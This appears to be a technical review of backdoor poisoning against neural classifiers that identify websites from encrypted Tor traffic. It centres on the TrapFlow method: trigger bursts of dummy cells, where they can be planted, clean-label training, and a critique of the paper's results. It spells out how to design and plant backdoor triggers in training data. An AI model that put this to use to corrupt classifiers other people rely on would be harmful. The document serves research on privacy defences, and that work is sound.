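# Backdoor poisoning of classifiers that identify websites from encrypted traffic

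## How websites are identified from encrypted traffic, and what a backdoor is

Website fingerprinting uses the timing, direction and amount of encrypted traffic to infer which website or page a person is loading, without breaking the encryption. An eavesdropper records the packets on the user's connection and gives the recording to a classifier, now almost always a neural network, which matches it against recordings of known pages. Most of the research concerns Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays that people use to browse anonymously, because identifying the site defeats Tor's main purpose.

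The classifier learns from recorded traffic, some of which passes through systems that other people control before the eavesdropper records it. To create a backdoor, someone who can alter part of this training traffic adds a hidden pattern to it, called the trigger. The trained classifier then handles ordinary traffic normally but outputs one chosen page, called the target page, whenever the trigger appears.

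The literature uses "attacker" for both sides of this contest, which makes the papers awkward to compare. In Tor research, the attacker is the eavesdropper; in machine learning research, it is whoever tampers with the model. *TrapFlow* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2024), the main study of backdoors in website fingerprinting, uses the word for the party who plants the backdoor when it defines backdoor learning, and for the eavesdropper one section later, where it calls the planter the "defender". "Attack success rate" also has two meanings. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as another name for the eavesdropper's accuracy, whereas in backdoor research it usually means the share of triggered inputs that the classifier gives the planter's chosen label. Here, the observer is the party who runs the fingerprinting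 classifier, and the poisoner is the party who plants the backdoor.

### What Tor hides and what it leaves visible

A Tor user's traffic travels through three relays. The browser wraps each message in layers of encryption, and each relay removes one layer, which reveals only the next machine on the route. The entry relay receives data from the user, the middle relay passes it on, and the exit relay sends it to the website, so no single relay has both the user's internet address and the destination.

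Tor also makes packet sizes more uniform by carrying data in 512-byte cells, which removed a feature that earlier fingerprinting relied on heavily. *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) recounts that when Herrmann and colleagues first tried fingerprinting on Tor in 2009, their classifier, which used the frequencies of packet lengths, identified the right site 3% of the time in a set of 775. Researchers then turned to the timing, direction and number of cells, which Tor does not hide. A news page with forty images and a dozen scripts produces a different pattern of requests and replies from a login form, and much of that pattern recurs on every visit. A run of cells in one direction is called a burst, and the sequence of bursts is one of the most useful features for identifying a page.

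The observer can be anyone able to see the traffic between the user and the entry relay: someone on the same wireless network, the administrator of the local network, the internet provider, the operators of the larger networks between the provider and the relay, or the operator of the entry relay. All of them can see the user's address but not which site the user is visiting. The usual threat model assumes a passive observer, who can record packets but not delay, drop, change or decrypt them. Sirinam and Juarez point out that the operator of the entry relay can separate the traffic by circuit, the path that Tor builds for a given destination, while an eavesdropper on the line sees all of the user's Tor traffic mixed in a single encrypted connection.

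Fingerprinting also works outside Tor, and the earliest studies looked at HTTPS, encrypted web proxies, OpenSSH and VPNs. An observer of ordinary HTTPS traffic often doesn't need fingerprinting, because the address lookup and the opening message of the encrypted connection can reveal the site's name. Protocols that encrypt both have been in development for years. Wang and Wood (2019) warned in *Network-Based Website Fingerprinting*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, that web traffic metadata would still need protection under these protocols.

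### From a page load to a guess

The observer first uses an automated browser to visit each page of interest many times through Tor, while a second program saves the packets. The observer knows which page the browser opened on each visit, so the traffic does not need to be labeled by hand.

Rimmer, Preuveneers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Website Fingerprinting through Deep Learning*, collected traces on a larger scale than anyone had tried before. They ran 240 Tor processes in parallel on 15 virtual machines, gave every page up to 285 seconds to load, left it open for another ten seconds, and recorded the time, direction and size of each packet. They worked out the sequence of cells from the packets and removed failed loads, duplicate sites and sites that showed every Tor visitor a CAPTCHA. Sirinam and Juarez loaded 100 popular homepages 1,250 times each and, after a similar clean-up,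 kept 1,000 traces for each of 95 sites. Later studies have reused this dataset. Nearly all of this work trains and tests only on homepages.

A trace is the recorded sequence from one page load. Written as pairs of a time in seconds and a direction, with +1 for a cell that the user sends and −1 for a cell that arrives, an unrealistically short one might read:

(0.00, +1), (0.02, +1), (0.21, −1), (0.22, −1), (0.24, −1), (0.32, +1), (0.47, −1), (0.48, −1)

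The browser sends a request of two cells, waits about a fifth of a second, receives three cells, requests something else and receives two more. Real traces often run to thousands of cells. The networks need an input of fixed length, so Sirinam and Juarez cut longer traces to 5,000 cells and padded shorter ones with zeros. Only 8,121 of their 95,000 traces had to be cut.

Training adjusts the network's weights over repeated rounds to raise the probability it assigns to the correct label of each training trace. Sirinam and Juarez trained on 80% of their traces, tuned the settings on 10% and tested on the remaining 10%. Thirty rounds took 64 minutes on a consumer graphics card. After training, the observer records an unlabelled trace from a user's connection, converts it to the same format as the training traces, and guesses the page to which the network assigns the highest probability.

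Classifiers lose accuracy as pages, browsers and network conditions change. *Enhancing Website Fingerprinting Attacks against Traffic Drift* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem a major barrier to practical use. The usual remedy is to collect fresh traces and retrain the classifier, which gives a poisoner another chance to tamper with the training data.

### The classifiers

Until about 2017, researchers mostly chose the features of a trace by hand (counts of cells, lengths of bursts, running totals) and passed them to a conventional learning algorithm. The best of these attacks identified more than 90% of traces correctly among 100 sites. Later attacks used neural networks that learn features from the traces. This matters for backdoors because such a network can learn any regularity that helps predict the label, including one that someone planted.

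Rimmer and colleagues' attack is called AWF. It takes only the sequence of +1s and −1s as input, and its accuracy was more than 96% on 100 sites and more than 94% on 900. In later comparisons, "AWF" usually means their convolutional network, which slides small filters along the sequence to detect recurring local patterns. DF, the attack of Sirinam and Juarez, uses the same input with a deeper convolutional network. Unlike AWF, it does not turn negative values into zero in the first layers, which is an odd choice when every incoming cell is a negative number. DF reached 98.3% accuracy on the 95 sites, compared with 94.9% for AWF on the same data.

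Several attacks over the next two years used packet timing or reduced the amount of training data that neural networks need. *Var-CNN* (Bhat, Lu and colleagues, 2018) adapted a well-known image-recognition network so that its filters span long stretches of a trace, and gave it the gaps between packets and some summary totals along with the directions. It reached 97.8% accuracy with 100 traces for each of 100 sites, while the earlier state of the art had needed about five times as much data to reach that level. *Tik-Tok* (Rahman, Sirinam and colleagues, 2019) kept DF's network but multiplied each packet's direction by its timestamp. This barely improved accuracy on unprotected traffic (98.4%), but it helped more where a defence had disturbed the directions. *Triplet Fingerprinting* (Sirinam, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) was designed for an observer with very few examples. Its network learns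 to place traces of the same site close together and traces of different sites far apart, so an observer can add a new site with only a handful of recordings. Its accuracy was up to 85% with five examples per site.

*Subverting Website Fingerprinting Defenses with Robust Traffic Representation* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presents RF (Robust Fingerprinting, not random forest), which divides the first 80 seconds of a page load into 44-millisecond slots and counts the cells in each direction in each slot. Scattered dummy cells and short delays change these counts only a little. Across nine defended settings, RF was on average 8.9% more accurate than Tik-Tok, the best existing attack.

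For the short trace above, the inputs look like this:

| Classifier | Year | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| AWF and DF | 2017, 2018 | +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, −1, −1, then zeros |
| Var-CNN | 2018 | the same directions; the gaps 0.02, 0.19, 0.01, 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.01; totals such as 8 cells and 0.48 seconds |
| Tik-Tok | 2019 | 0.00, 0.02, −0.21, −0.22, −0.24, 0.32, −0.47, −0.48, then zeros |
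| RF (here with slots of 0.1 seconds) | 2023 | outgoing 2, 0, 0, 1, 0; incoming 0, 0, 3, 0, 2 |

These differences affect what a trigger has to look like. Three dummy cells that arrive just after the opening request shift every later cell by three places in DF's input, but only raise one count by three in RF's.

All of these attacks assume that the user opens one page at a time and that the observer can tell where each page load starts and ends. TMWF and ARES, both from 2023, were early attempts to remove the first assumption by identifying pages in traffic from several browser tabs at once. Both use transformers, the architecture behind large language models, which can weigh every part of a sequence against every other part. *Towards Robust Multi-tab Website Fingerprinting* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the extended account of ARES.

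The poisoning experiments rely on attacks from before 2025, but the field has since moved on. Cui and colleagues' survey describes newer work with graph networks, state-space models and some first uses of large language models, with the best closed-world scores above 99%. They expect classifiers trained on public datasets to do worse in practice, because almost all of these datasets come from automated crawls of homepages, often with the browser's cache switched off and the traces already separated.

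### Closed and open worlds

Most of the percentages so far come from closed-world tests, in which people visit only pages that the classifier has trained on. In these tests, accuracy is the share of traces that receive the right label. This is a fair way to compare classifiers, but it poorly predicts how well surveillance would work in practice, because no observer can train on the whole web. Cui and colleagues note that the field generally treats closed-world scores as an upper bound.

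In an open-world test, people also visit pages the classifier was not trained on. The observer monitors a list of pages, and the classifier has to determine whether a trace comes from a monitored page and, if so, which one. Sirinam and Juarez tested DF against 20,000 unmonitored sites. When they tuned it to avoid false alarms, 99% of the traces it flagged came from monitored sites (its precision), and it flagged 94% of all monitored traces (its recall).

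Precision depends heavily on how rare the monitored pages are. An older attack, k-fingerprinting by Hayes and Danezis, identified 88% of monitored traces and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others. If one page load in a thousand is monitored, a classifier with those error rates would find 88 of the 100 monitored loads among 100,000 and raise about 500 false alarms. In principle, a poisoner in an open world could also use a backdoor to make the classifier label a monitored page "unmonitored".

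### What a backdoor is

Ordinary defences against fingerprinting add dummy packets or delays to try to blur the pattern. WTF-PAD, for instance, fills suspicious gaps with dummy packets. In Sirinam and Juarez's tests, its data overhead (dummy traffic as a share of real traffic) was 64%. DF still identified 90.7% of the protected traces because the observer had trained it on protected traces, as an observer who knows the defence usually can. Liang and colleagues expect the observer to train on altered traffic, so they design the alteration to make the classifier learn the wrong thing.

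The definition is easiest to see in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Let x be a trace, y its label, and p(y | x) the probability that the network assigns to that label. For N training traces the loss is

L = − Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), summed over all N traces.

A trace contributes nothing when the network gives its label a probability of 1, and contributes more and more as that probability falls towards zero. Now let M of the N traces carry a trigger. Write x̂ for a trace after the poisoner has added the trigger, and η(y) for the label under which the altered trace enters the training set. The loss then has two parts:

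L = − Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), over the N − M clean traces
  − Σ log p(η(yⱼ) | x̂ⱼ), over the M poisoned traces.

The observer minimises the sum and need not know that it has two parts. The clean part trains the classifier to match ordinary traces to the right pages, as before, and the poisoned part trains it to assign traces containing the trigger to the target page. A network with enough capacity can learn both, because the trigger distinguishes the poisoned traces from the clean ones. The trained classifier then works normally unless a trace contains the trigger.

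The poisoning rate is M divided by N, and it means little unless the reader knows what N counts. In a collection of 95 sites with 1,000 traces each, a poisoner who alters 100 traces of one site has poisoned 10% of that site's traces and about 0.1% of the collection.

The idea goes back to BadNets, a 2017 paper on image classifiers by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg. They trained a street-sign classifier that worked normally except that it classified stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs.

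That was flipped-label poisoning. The poisoner adds the trigger to examples of other classes and also files them under the target label, so η(y) differs from y, and the network gets direct evidence that the trigger outweighs everything else in the input. Liang and colleagues write their own formula in this way, then set the method aside for website fingerprinting. The observer makes the training visits and labels them, and is not going to load Google and file the result under YouTube. A poisoner out on the network can touch the traffic and nothing else. (An insider could still flip labels, and so could someone who tampers with a shared collection before the observer downloads it.)

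Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct, so η(y) = y. In its simplest form, the poisoner adds the trigger to genuine training loads of the target page, so that the network learns to associate the trigger with that page, and later adds the same trigger to loads of other pages. The network learns this association less directly, because it can also recognize the poisoned training loads by the target page's own pattern. TrapFlow also keeps the labels correct, and its trigger is a few extra incoming cells.

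Evasion leaves the training alone. Somebody alters a trace at the time of use so that an honestly trained classifier misidentifies it. The usual objection is that the observer can collect altered traces and train on them, after which the alteration stops working, whereas a backdoor depends on that retraining. The same extra cells can serve both purposes. If the observer has trained only on clean traces, TrapFlow's trigger is still unfamiliar to the classifier and causes some errors, though Liang and colleagues describe the protection in this case as relatively limited. A drop in accuracy on triggered traffic is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless one also knows what the classifier was trained on.

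Some poisoning has no trigger or target page and only makes the classifier less accurate on every page. An observer can notice this because accuracy on the test traces falls. The simple clean-label backdoor does not lower this accuracy. Even if the observer sets aside a tenth of a poisoned crawl for testing, the triggered traces in that tenth are real loads of the target page, so the classifier labels them correctly.

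## Theory: how a trigger enters the training data and why a classifier learns it

A poisoner needs access to traffic while the observer collects training traces, to plant the trigger, and again later while people browse, to activate it. Few network positions give good access at both times.

### Routes into the training data

A website's server receives the requests for its own pages and can add extra data to its responses. ALPaCA, an older defence that runs on the server, pads the objects on a page at random and adds extra ones. Tor carries this padding as page content, so it reaches the user as ordinary incoming cells. The server can set only how many bytes it sends and when, so it has loose control over where the cells appear in the trace. It can make its own page the target, but the backdoor protects visitors to other pages, and it can't make those pages' servers add the trigger.

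An exit relay carries traffic for many sites, and its operator can see which site each connection goes to. They usually can't tell which page of an HTTPS site someone is loading, but most fingerprinting studies use only homepages. The operator can add dummy cells when the observer's crawler loads the target page, and later when someone loads another site. They can do this only on circuits that pass through their relay. Tor chooses exit relays at random, weighted mainly by bandwidth, so a poisoner's relay is chosen more often if it runs on a fast machine. *Improved Website Fingerprinting on Tor* (Wang and Goldberg, 2013) reports that the top 1% of relays had 29% of the network's bandwidth in July 2013.

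The share of a crawl that one relay can alter also depends on how the observer collects traces. Wang and Goldberg recorded 40 traces for each of 100 sites in batches of four, and used a single circuit for each batch. A hostile exit relay on one of those circuits could have altered a tenth of the target page's traces. Entry and middle relays can also add dummy cells, but they can't see the destination, so they would have to fingerprint the traffic to identify loads of the target page.

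Tampering with a shared dataset gives the poisoner much more freedom. Many researchers download the same recordings, and a poisoner who alters the files first can read every trace in full, change cells travelling in both directions and rewrite the labels. But the poisoner still needs a way to add the trigger to live traffic afterwards.

An observer might also hire someone to train the classifier, or download a trained one. The trainer then controls the data, the labels and the training procedure, and can develop the trigger and the classifier together. *TrojanFlow* (Ning, Xin and Wu, 2022) does this for general network-traffic classifiers.

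### From the web server to the exit relay

Liang and colleagues have changed their position on where to plant the trigger. They posted the first version of their paper in December 2024 as *Red Pill and Blue Pill* (2024), and called the method CWFD, for Controllable Website Fingerprint Defense. In that version the web server adds the trigger, and they gave a good reason for this: if a Tor relay added the dummy cells, the observer could simply drop all of Tor's dummy packets while collecting training traces. (Their live prototype did use a relay, because a ready-made platform for testing defences works there.)

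The revised paper renames the method TrapFlow and moves the trigger to the exit relay. This makes deployment easier because one relay can cover many websites without their cooperation, but it revives the objection from the first version.

The observer runs the Tor client that makes the training visits. That client decrypts every cell it receives and has to recognize the dummy cells to discard them. An exit relay can't disguise them as part of an HTTPS page, because stray bytes would break the encrypted connection between the browser and the website. The observer can therefore identify the dummies by having the client log which cells it discards. Wang and Goldberg did something similar when they modified Tor to mark flow-control cells in 100 of their own traces. Liang and colleagues randomize the positions of the dummy cells to make them harder to detect and remove, but this doesn't hide them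 from an observer who can log them at the client.

If the observer removed the dummies, the classifier would train on clean traces and no backdoor would form. The observer could not remove dummies from other people's traffic, because only those people's clients can decrypt it, so the trigger would still cause some errors as an evasion attack. Padding from a web server is harder to remove because the browser receives it as part of the page.

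### Why the labels stay correct

The observer's own crawler assigns the labels, so a poisoner on the network normally has to leave them correct.

The label describes the address that the crawler requested, not the page that arrived, which leaves a small loophole. For example, Google redirects a Canadian visitor from google.com to google.ca, and a Tor user appears to be wherever the exit relay is, so the same address can lead to different pages on different circuits. Wang and Goldberg ran into this harmless form of the problem and edited their list of sites by hand to avoid it. A website's owner could exploit the loophole by serving traffic shaped like another site's, which would have much the same effect as a wrong label. But the owner could do this only under the site's own address, and an exit relay can't substitute the content of an HTTPS site.

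### TrapFlow's trigger

TrapFlow's trigger consists of m bursts of dummy incoming cells. The list k = [k₁, …, kₘ] gives their positions in the trace, and δ = [δ₁, …, δₘ] gives the number of cells in each. If t[n] and d[n] are the time and direction of the nth real cell, then a trace x of L cells with two bursts becomes

x̂ = w(x, k, δ) =
(t[1], d[1]), …, (t[k₁−1], d[k₁−1]),
δ₁ copies of (t[k₁], −1),
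(t[k₁], d[k₁]), …, (t[k₂−1], d[k₂−1]),
δ₂ copies of (t[k₂], −1),
(t[k₂], d[k₂]), …, (t[L], d[L]).

The poisoner inserts each burst of dummy cells just before a chosen real cell and gives the dummies that cell's timestamp. The real cells keep their order and timestamps.

Take the short trace from earlier, which has eight cells:

(0.00, +1), (0.02, +1), (0.21, −1), (0.22, −1), (0.24, −1), (0.32, +1), (0.47, −1), (0.48, −1)

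Inserting three dummy cells before cell 3 and three more before cell 7, so that k = [3, 7] and δ = [3, 3], gives (dummies in bold):

(0.00, +1), (0.02, +1), **(0.21, −1), (0.21, −1), (0.21, −1)**, (0.21, −1), (0.22, −1), (0.24, −1), (0.32, +1), **(0.47, −1), (0.47, −1), (0.47, −1)**, (0.47, −1), (0.48, −1)

The trace now has 14 cells, and the data overhead is 6/8, or 75%. DF receives two +1s, six −1s, one +1 and five −1s, in that order. In RF's input, which uses 0.1-second slots, the incoming counts change from 0, 0, 3, 0, 2 to 0, 0, 6, 0, 5, and the outgoing counts stay the same.

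The last cell still arrives at 0.48 seconds, so the time overhead is zero. The formula gives this result because it allows any number of dummy cells to arrive at the same instant. Liang and colleagues insert 4,000 or 20,000 dummy cells in a trace, usually in seven bursts. A real connection would need time to carry them, since 20,000 cells are about 10 megabytes. The formula also omits the client's replies. Under the flow-control rules that Wang and Goldberg describe, a Tor client sends one control cell for every 100 cells it receives on a circuit and another for every 50 on a stream. If a web server sent 20,000 dummy cells as page data in one stream, the client would send about 600 extra cells, which would also become part of the trigger.

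The poisoner uses the same kind of bursts to plant and activate the backdoor. In the practical version of TrapFlow, the bursts vary in position and length from one page load to the next, so there is no fixed pattern like the sticker on BadNets' stop signs. The triggered traces share only a general property, several unusually long runs of incoming cells, and the classifier has to learn that property.

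### The trigger must be rare on other pages

For the classifier to learn that the trigger means the target page, the trigger has to be rare in the training traces of other pages. If the training set contains A triggered traces of the target page and B triggered traces of other pages, then the trigger on its own points to the target page with probability

A / (A + B).

If the training data contains 50 triggered traces of the target page and none of any other page, the fraction of triggered traces that come from the target page is 1. Adding 50 triggered traces spread over other pages lowers it to 0.5. If all 95 pages carry the trigger equally often, the fraction is 1/95, and the trigger gives no information about the page.

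This creates a practical problem for the poisoner, because the observer's crawler and an ordinary user both arrive through Tor with much the same browser. Liang and colleagues let the poisoner switch between a "blue pill" state, which leaves other pages' traffic unaltered, and a "red pill" state, which adds the trigger to it. But the poisoner doesn't know when observers crawl. An observer who retrains during the red-pill state will collect triggered traces of many pages, all correctly labeled, which weaken the link between the trigger and the target.

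The revised paper's introduction claims that putting the trigger into all categories of traffic when the observer retrains makes the model associate unrelated traffic with the same label. That doesn't follow if the labels are correct. Thousands of dummy cells might still lower the observer's accuracy by hiding each page's own pattern, but that would be ordinary obfuscation rather than a backdoor.

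The poisoner therefore does best against an observer who trains at the right moment and then keeps the classifier for a while. Such observers may well exist. *On Realistically Attacking Tor with Website Fingerprinting* (Wang and Goldberg, 2016) points out that an observer outside the laboratory may be unable to keep the training data fresh. But such an observer would also give the poisoner fewer chances to plant the backdoor.

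### Why a weak trigger fails

Liang and colleagues cite findings from image classification that poisoning with correct labels generally works less well than poisoning with flipped labels. They explain the difficulty with a first-order approximation. Let φ be the part of the network that turns a trace into features, and treat the poisoned trace as the clean trace plus a small change, x̂ ≈ x + δ, where δ now stands for the whole difference between the two. Then

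φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x) + J(x)δ,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input. If δ is very small, so is J(x)δ, and the poisoned trace has almost the same features as the clean one.

They then compare the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the network's weights. If the poisoned trace x̂ and the clean trace x are nearly the same and have the same label, their gradients are nearly the same too. Training on x̂ then changes the network in about the same way as training on x would, and the network may not learn the trigger. Liang and colleagues conclude that a trigger needs a minimum number of cells and should move the features as far as possible from those of clean traces.

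TrapFlow presents this as a lemma and a theorem, but it is a heuristic. The lemma measures the size of the change by the number of altered entries, and a few altered entries can move the features a long way if the derivatives are large. Evasion attacks rely on this, including TrapFlow's own fallback against classifiers trained on clean traces. Inserting cells also differs from adding a small δ, because it shifts every later cell. In the eight-cell trace, a single dummy before cell 2 changes five of the first nine places in DF's input. The argument shows at most that a trigger can be too weak to learn, so experiments are needed to find out whether the classifier learns a bigger one.

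The argument also leaves out the earlier difficulty that the network can recognize the poisoned traces by the target page's own pattern, and the loss shows how much this matters.

 

When every poisoned trace comes from the target page T, the poisoned part of the loss is

− Σ log p(T | x̂ⱼ), over the M poisoned traces.

Learning either the trigger or T's own pattern lowers this sum. The derivative of each term with respect to the network's raw score for T is p(T | x̂) − 1. When the network gives T a probability of 0.5, the derivative is −0.5 and the trace still strongly influences training. At a probability of 0.99, the derivative is −0.01. Once the network recognizes the page from T's own pattern, the poisoned traces therefore have very little effect on training, whatever trigger they contain.

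A poisoner can give the classifier more reason to rely on the trigger by making the page harder to recognize. In 2018 work on images, which Liang and colleagues cite, Turner, Tsipras and Madry did this by distorting the poisoned images. TrapFlow does not alter the page's own cells, but its largest trigger may have a similar effect. That trigger's seven bursts total 20,000 cells, or about 2,857 each. DF reads only the first 5,000 cells of a trace, so two early bursts are enough to push most of the page's own traffic out of its input.

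### How TrapFlow chooses the bursts

The poisoner doesn't know the observer's network and can't measure how far a trigger moves its features. Liang and colleagues therefore use the distance between the traces themselves as a substitute. For a fixed budget of ε dummy cells, they look for the positions and burst lengths that

maximise D(w(x, k, δ), x), subject to δ₁ + … + δₘ = ε,

where D is a "Fast Levenshtein-like" distance. Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another.

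Trying every combination of positions and lengths would take too long, so Liang and colleagues fix one and optimise the other. In the static trigger, all bursts have the same length, and a greedy search chooses their positions. The search draws 20 random candidate positions, tries a burst at each and keeps those that increase the distance most. This requires the complete trace, which isn't available while a page is still loading, and they treat the method as an idealised comparison. Someone who tampers with a shared dataset could use it to plant the backdoor, but not to activate it.

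The dynamic trigger works on live traffic. It picks positions at random and uses an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time, to choose the length of each burst from the cells that have passed so far. Liang and colleagues train it on Rimmer and colleagues' recordings, without any access to the observer's classifier, to minimise

−D(x, x̂) + λ(S − Δmax)²,

where S is the total number of dummy cells, Δmax is the budget and λ sets how strictly the LSTM must keep to it. The first term rewards distance. The second penalizes totals on either side of the budget, so Δmax acts as a target more than as an upper limit.

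### What the distance can and cannot optimise

With exact Levenshtein distance, this objective would not help the poisoner choose where to put the cells. Liang and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from the definition. If the poisoner inserts Δ cells into a trace and the trace isn't truncated, the distance between the original and altered traces is exactly Δ, wherever the cells go. It is at most Δ because deleting the inserted cells restores the original, and at least Δ because the altered trace is Δ cells longer and each edit changes the length by at most one.

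The eight-cell trace shows this. The last column below counts the positions where the two traces differ after they are aligned at the start and the shorter one is padded with zeros at the end.

| Bursts of three go before | Resulting directions | Exact edit distance | Places that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cells 7 and 8 | + + − − − + − − − − − − − − | 6 | 6 |
| cells 3 and 7 | + + − − − − − − + − − − − − | 6 | 7 |
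| cells 2 and 6 | + − − − + − − − − − − + − − | 6 | 9 |

Every candidate in the static search would give the same distance. The published algorithm replaces its current choice only when another candidate gives a strictly larger distance, so it would keep the first position it tried. With D equal to S, the LSTM's loss becomes −S + λ(S − Δmax)², which is smallest when S = Δmax + 1/(2λ). This fixes the total number of dummy cells but not how they are divided among the bursts.

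Fixed-length inputs change the result. If the software pads both traces with zeros to the same length before comparing them, the exact distance lies between Δ and 2Δ and can depend on where the burst is placed. If it cuts them at 5,000 cells, any burst after the cut has no effect on the distance, which favours early positions.

Otherwise, placement can affect the objective only because TrapFlow uses an approximation. It comes from a 2013 paper by Wang and Goldberg, who used it to compare traces quickly when identifying websites. The standard calculation of edit distance fills in a table with an entry for every pair of cells, so comparing traces of m and n cells takes about m × n steps. Wang and Goldberg's version takes about m + n steps and ran around 2,000 times faster in their tests. It was also a cruder measure of similarity. A classifier that used it identified 70% of traces among 100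 sites, compared with 91% for their best edit-distance method. In his doctoral thesis, *Website Fingerprinting* (2015), Wang, who later worked on TrapFlow, describes the attack built on this version as a quick approximation of an edit-distance computation.

A method that takes m + n steps can't fill in the whole table, so it needs shortcuts, which can make some placements score higher than others. Any such preference reflects the approximation error and has no obvious connection to what the observer's network can learn easily. Liang and colleagues write that they chose the fast distance for its speed and because it outperformed two other edit distances, optimal string alignment and Damerau-Levenshtein. Both of these also allow swaps, but a swap doesn't change the length of a sequence, so both would equal Δ here too if every operation costs one.

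Placement may still matter to the classifier. The last column of the table shows that DF's input changes by different amounts, and RF's input changes when a burst moves to another time slot. Edit distance is a poor guide to these differences. The generated triggers do seem to help, since they cut the average accuracy of six classifiers to 5.9%, compared with 42.6% for random triggers with correct labels. The objective as written doesn't explain that gap, but the approximation may happen to favour useful burst lengths, or the LSTM may group the cells in a way that is easier to learn.

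### Matching the target page

The distance objective also does not depend on the target page. It pushes a trace away from its original form in any direction, and the target matters only when the poisoner chooses which page's training loads to alter. The revised paper adds a variant that aligns the trigger with the target page's statistics.

Alignment should help most when the observer has trained only on clean traces, because the dummy cells then make other pages look more like the target page. The distance objective alone would only make them look unusual. Alignment could also make the poisoned training traces harder to detect as anomalies. But it makes the trigger harder to plant. The more the trigger resembles the target page's normal traffic, the less it adds to what the network can already learn from that page's clean traces, so the network is less likely to learn the trigger as a separate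 sign of the page.

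## Poisoning experiments on recorded web traffic

The main evidence for TrapFlow comes from simulations. Liang and colleagues added dummy cells to existing recordings of page loads, trained classifiers on some of the altered recordings, and measured how often the classifiers still identified the right page. With the largest trigger, accuracy fell from about 99% to single digits. Most of that drop also occurs with an unpoisoned classifier, so it is weak evidence of a backdoor.

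### How the tests worked

Most of the tests use Sirinam and Juarez's recordings of 95 monitored pages, along with 40,000 traces of unmonitored pages. Liang and colleagues used 80% of the traces for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. This gave each classifier 76,000 training traces in the closed world, or 800 per page.

The experiments covered six neural classifiers: RF, DF, Tik-Tok, Var-CNN, TMWF and ARES. Every trace contained a single page load, and each network trained for 30 rounds. The revised paper also includes tests of k-fingerprinting and CUMUL, two older classifiers that use hand-chosen features.

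The experiments used a heavy trigger, which adds 20,000 dummy cells to each trace, and a light one, which adds 4,000. Each run targeted one monitored page and added the trigger to some of that page's training traces without changing their labels. After training, accuracy was measured on test traces with the trigger added. The results were averaged over ten randomly chosen target pages.

The experiments also included several ordinary defences, run on the same recordings. FRONT adds dummy packets at random, mostly near the start of a page load. Palette groups pages with similar traffic and reshapes the traffic in each group to match a common pattern. Tamaraw sends packets at fixed intervals and pads each trace to a set length, which is effective but slow.

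### Closed-world accuracy

The table gives accuracy for three of the six neural classifiers. Lower numbers are better for the user.

| Defence | Data overhead (%) | Time overhead (%) | RF (%) | DF (%) | ARES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| FRONT | 79.0 | 0 | 96.8 | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| Palette | 122.5 | 9.0 | 31.6 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Tamaraw | 143.4 | 28.0 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
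| TrapFlow, light dynamic trigger | 14.7 | 0 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 12.7 |
| TrapFlow, heavy dynamic trigger | 73.7 | 0 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| TrapFlow, heavy static trigger | 73.7 | 0 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 6.1 |

The heavy dynamic trigger kept the accuracy of all six neural classifiers below 8%. With the light trigger, accuracy ranged from 9.6% for Var-CNN to 18.2% for TMWF. The static trigger, whose placement requires the complete trace, lowered accuracy by only one or two points more than the dynamic one. A poisoner working on live traffic would therefore lose little by not knowing the rest of the trace, at least in simulation.

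Small differences in this table probably mean little. *Red Pill and Blue Pill* also reports a separate baseline for the dynamic trigger in its countermeasure tests, with no countermeasure in use. RF scores 1.3% and Tik-Tok 9.4% in that baseline, compared with 5.8% and 4.7% in the main results. When two runs of the same method differ this much, it is hard to rank triggers that are a point or two apart.

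The results carry over to a second dataset, DS-19, which has 100 monitored pages with 100 traces each. Liang and colleagues applied the trigger-generating network to DS-19 unchanged, although it had been trained only on Rimmer and colleagues' recordings. The light trigger cut RF to 7.2%, DF to 4.9%, Tik-Tok to 6.1% and Var-CNN to 6.3%.

### How much of the drop comes from poisoning

Adding thousands of unfamiliar cells to a trace can cause a classifier to mislabel it even without poisoning. Liang and colleagues measured this effect by adding the heavy trigger to test traces for classifiers trained only on clean traffic. RF's accuracy fell to 17.1% and DF's to 11.9%. After poisoning with the heavy static trigger, the figures were 4.7% and 2.8%.

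RF loses 94.3 points in total, including 81.9 (87%) with the trigger alone, without any poisoning. For DF, the share is about 90%. Evasion therefore accounts for most of the drop. Poisoning removes about three quarters of the correct identifications that remain after the trigger alone, but this effect is much smaller than a drop from 99% to 5% suggests.

The size of the trigger explains why a clean classifier does so badly. Suppose a page load has 4,000 real cells, and the poisoner adds a burst of 2,857 dummies after every 500 of them. DF's 5,000-cell input then holds 500 real cells, 2,857 dummies, another 500 real cells and 1,143 dummies. DF gets a quarter of the page and never receives about 16,000 of the dummy cells. A classifier trained on whole page loads could hardly cope with that, backdoor or not. (If Liang and colleagues gave DF a longer input, it would receive more of the page.)

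The simulation gives every dummy in a burst the same timestamp, so each burst adds 2,857 incoming cells to a single 44-millisecond slot in RF's input. That is a download rate of about 266 megabits per second, which an ordinary page load over Tor is very unlikely to reach. Clean training data would have contained no similar examples.

With the light trigger, the same page load would have bursts of 571 cells, and DF would receive 2,500 of the 4,000 real cells. Evasion alone should be weaker here, but the control used only the heavy trigger, so it's unclear how much of the light trigger's effect comes from poisoning.

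A different comparison in *Red Pill and Blue Pill* gives better evidence that poisoned training can change a classifier's behaviour. It uses random triggers and varies only the labels. The six classifiers identified an average of 42.6% of triggered traces when the poisoned traces kept their correct labels, but only 11.4% when the poisoner also assigned false labels. This 31-point gap is hard to explain by evasion, because the classifiers were tested on the same kind of trigger. However, the evidence applies to flipped-label poisoning, which TrapFlow doesn't use.

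The random triggers with correct-label poisoning also did worse than the optimised heavy trigger without poisoning. If both had the same number of cells, TrapFlow's optimisation may mainly make the trigger better at evasion.

### Whether triggered traces reach the target page

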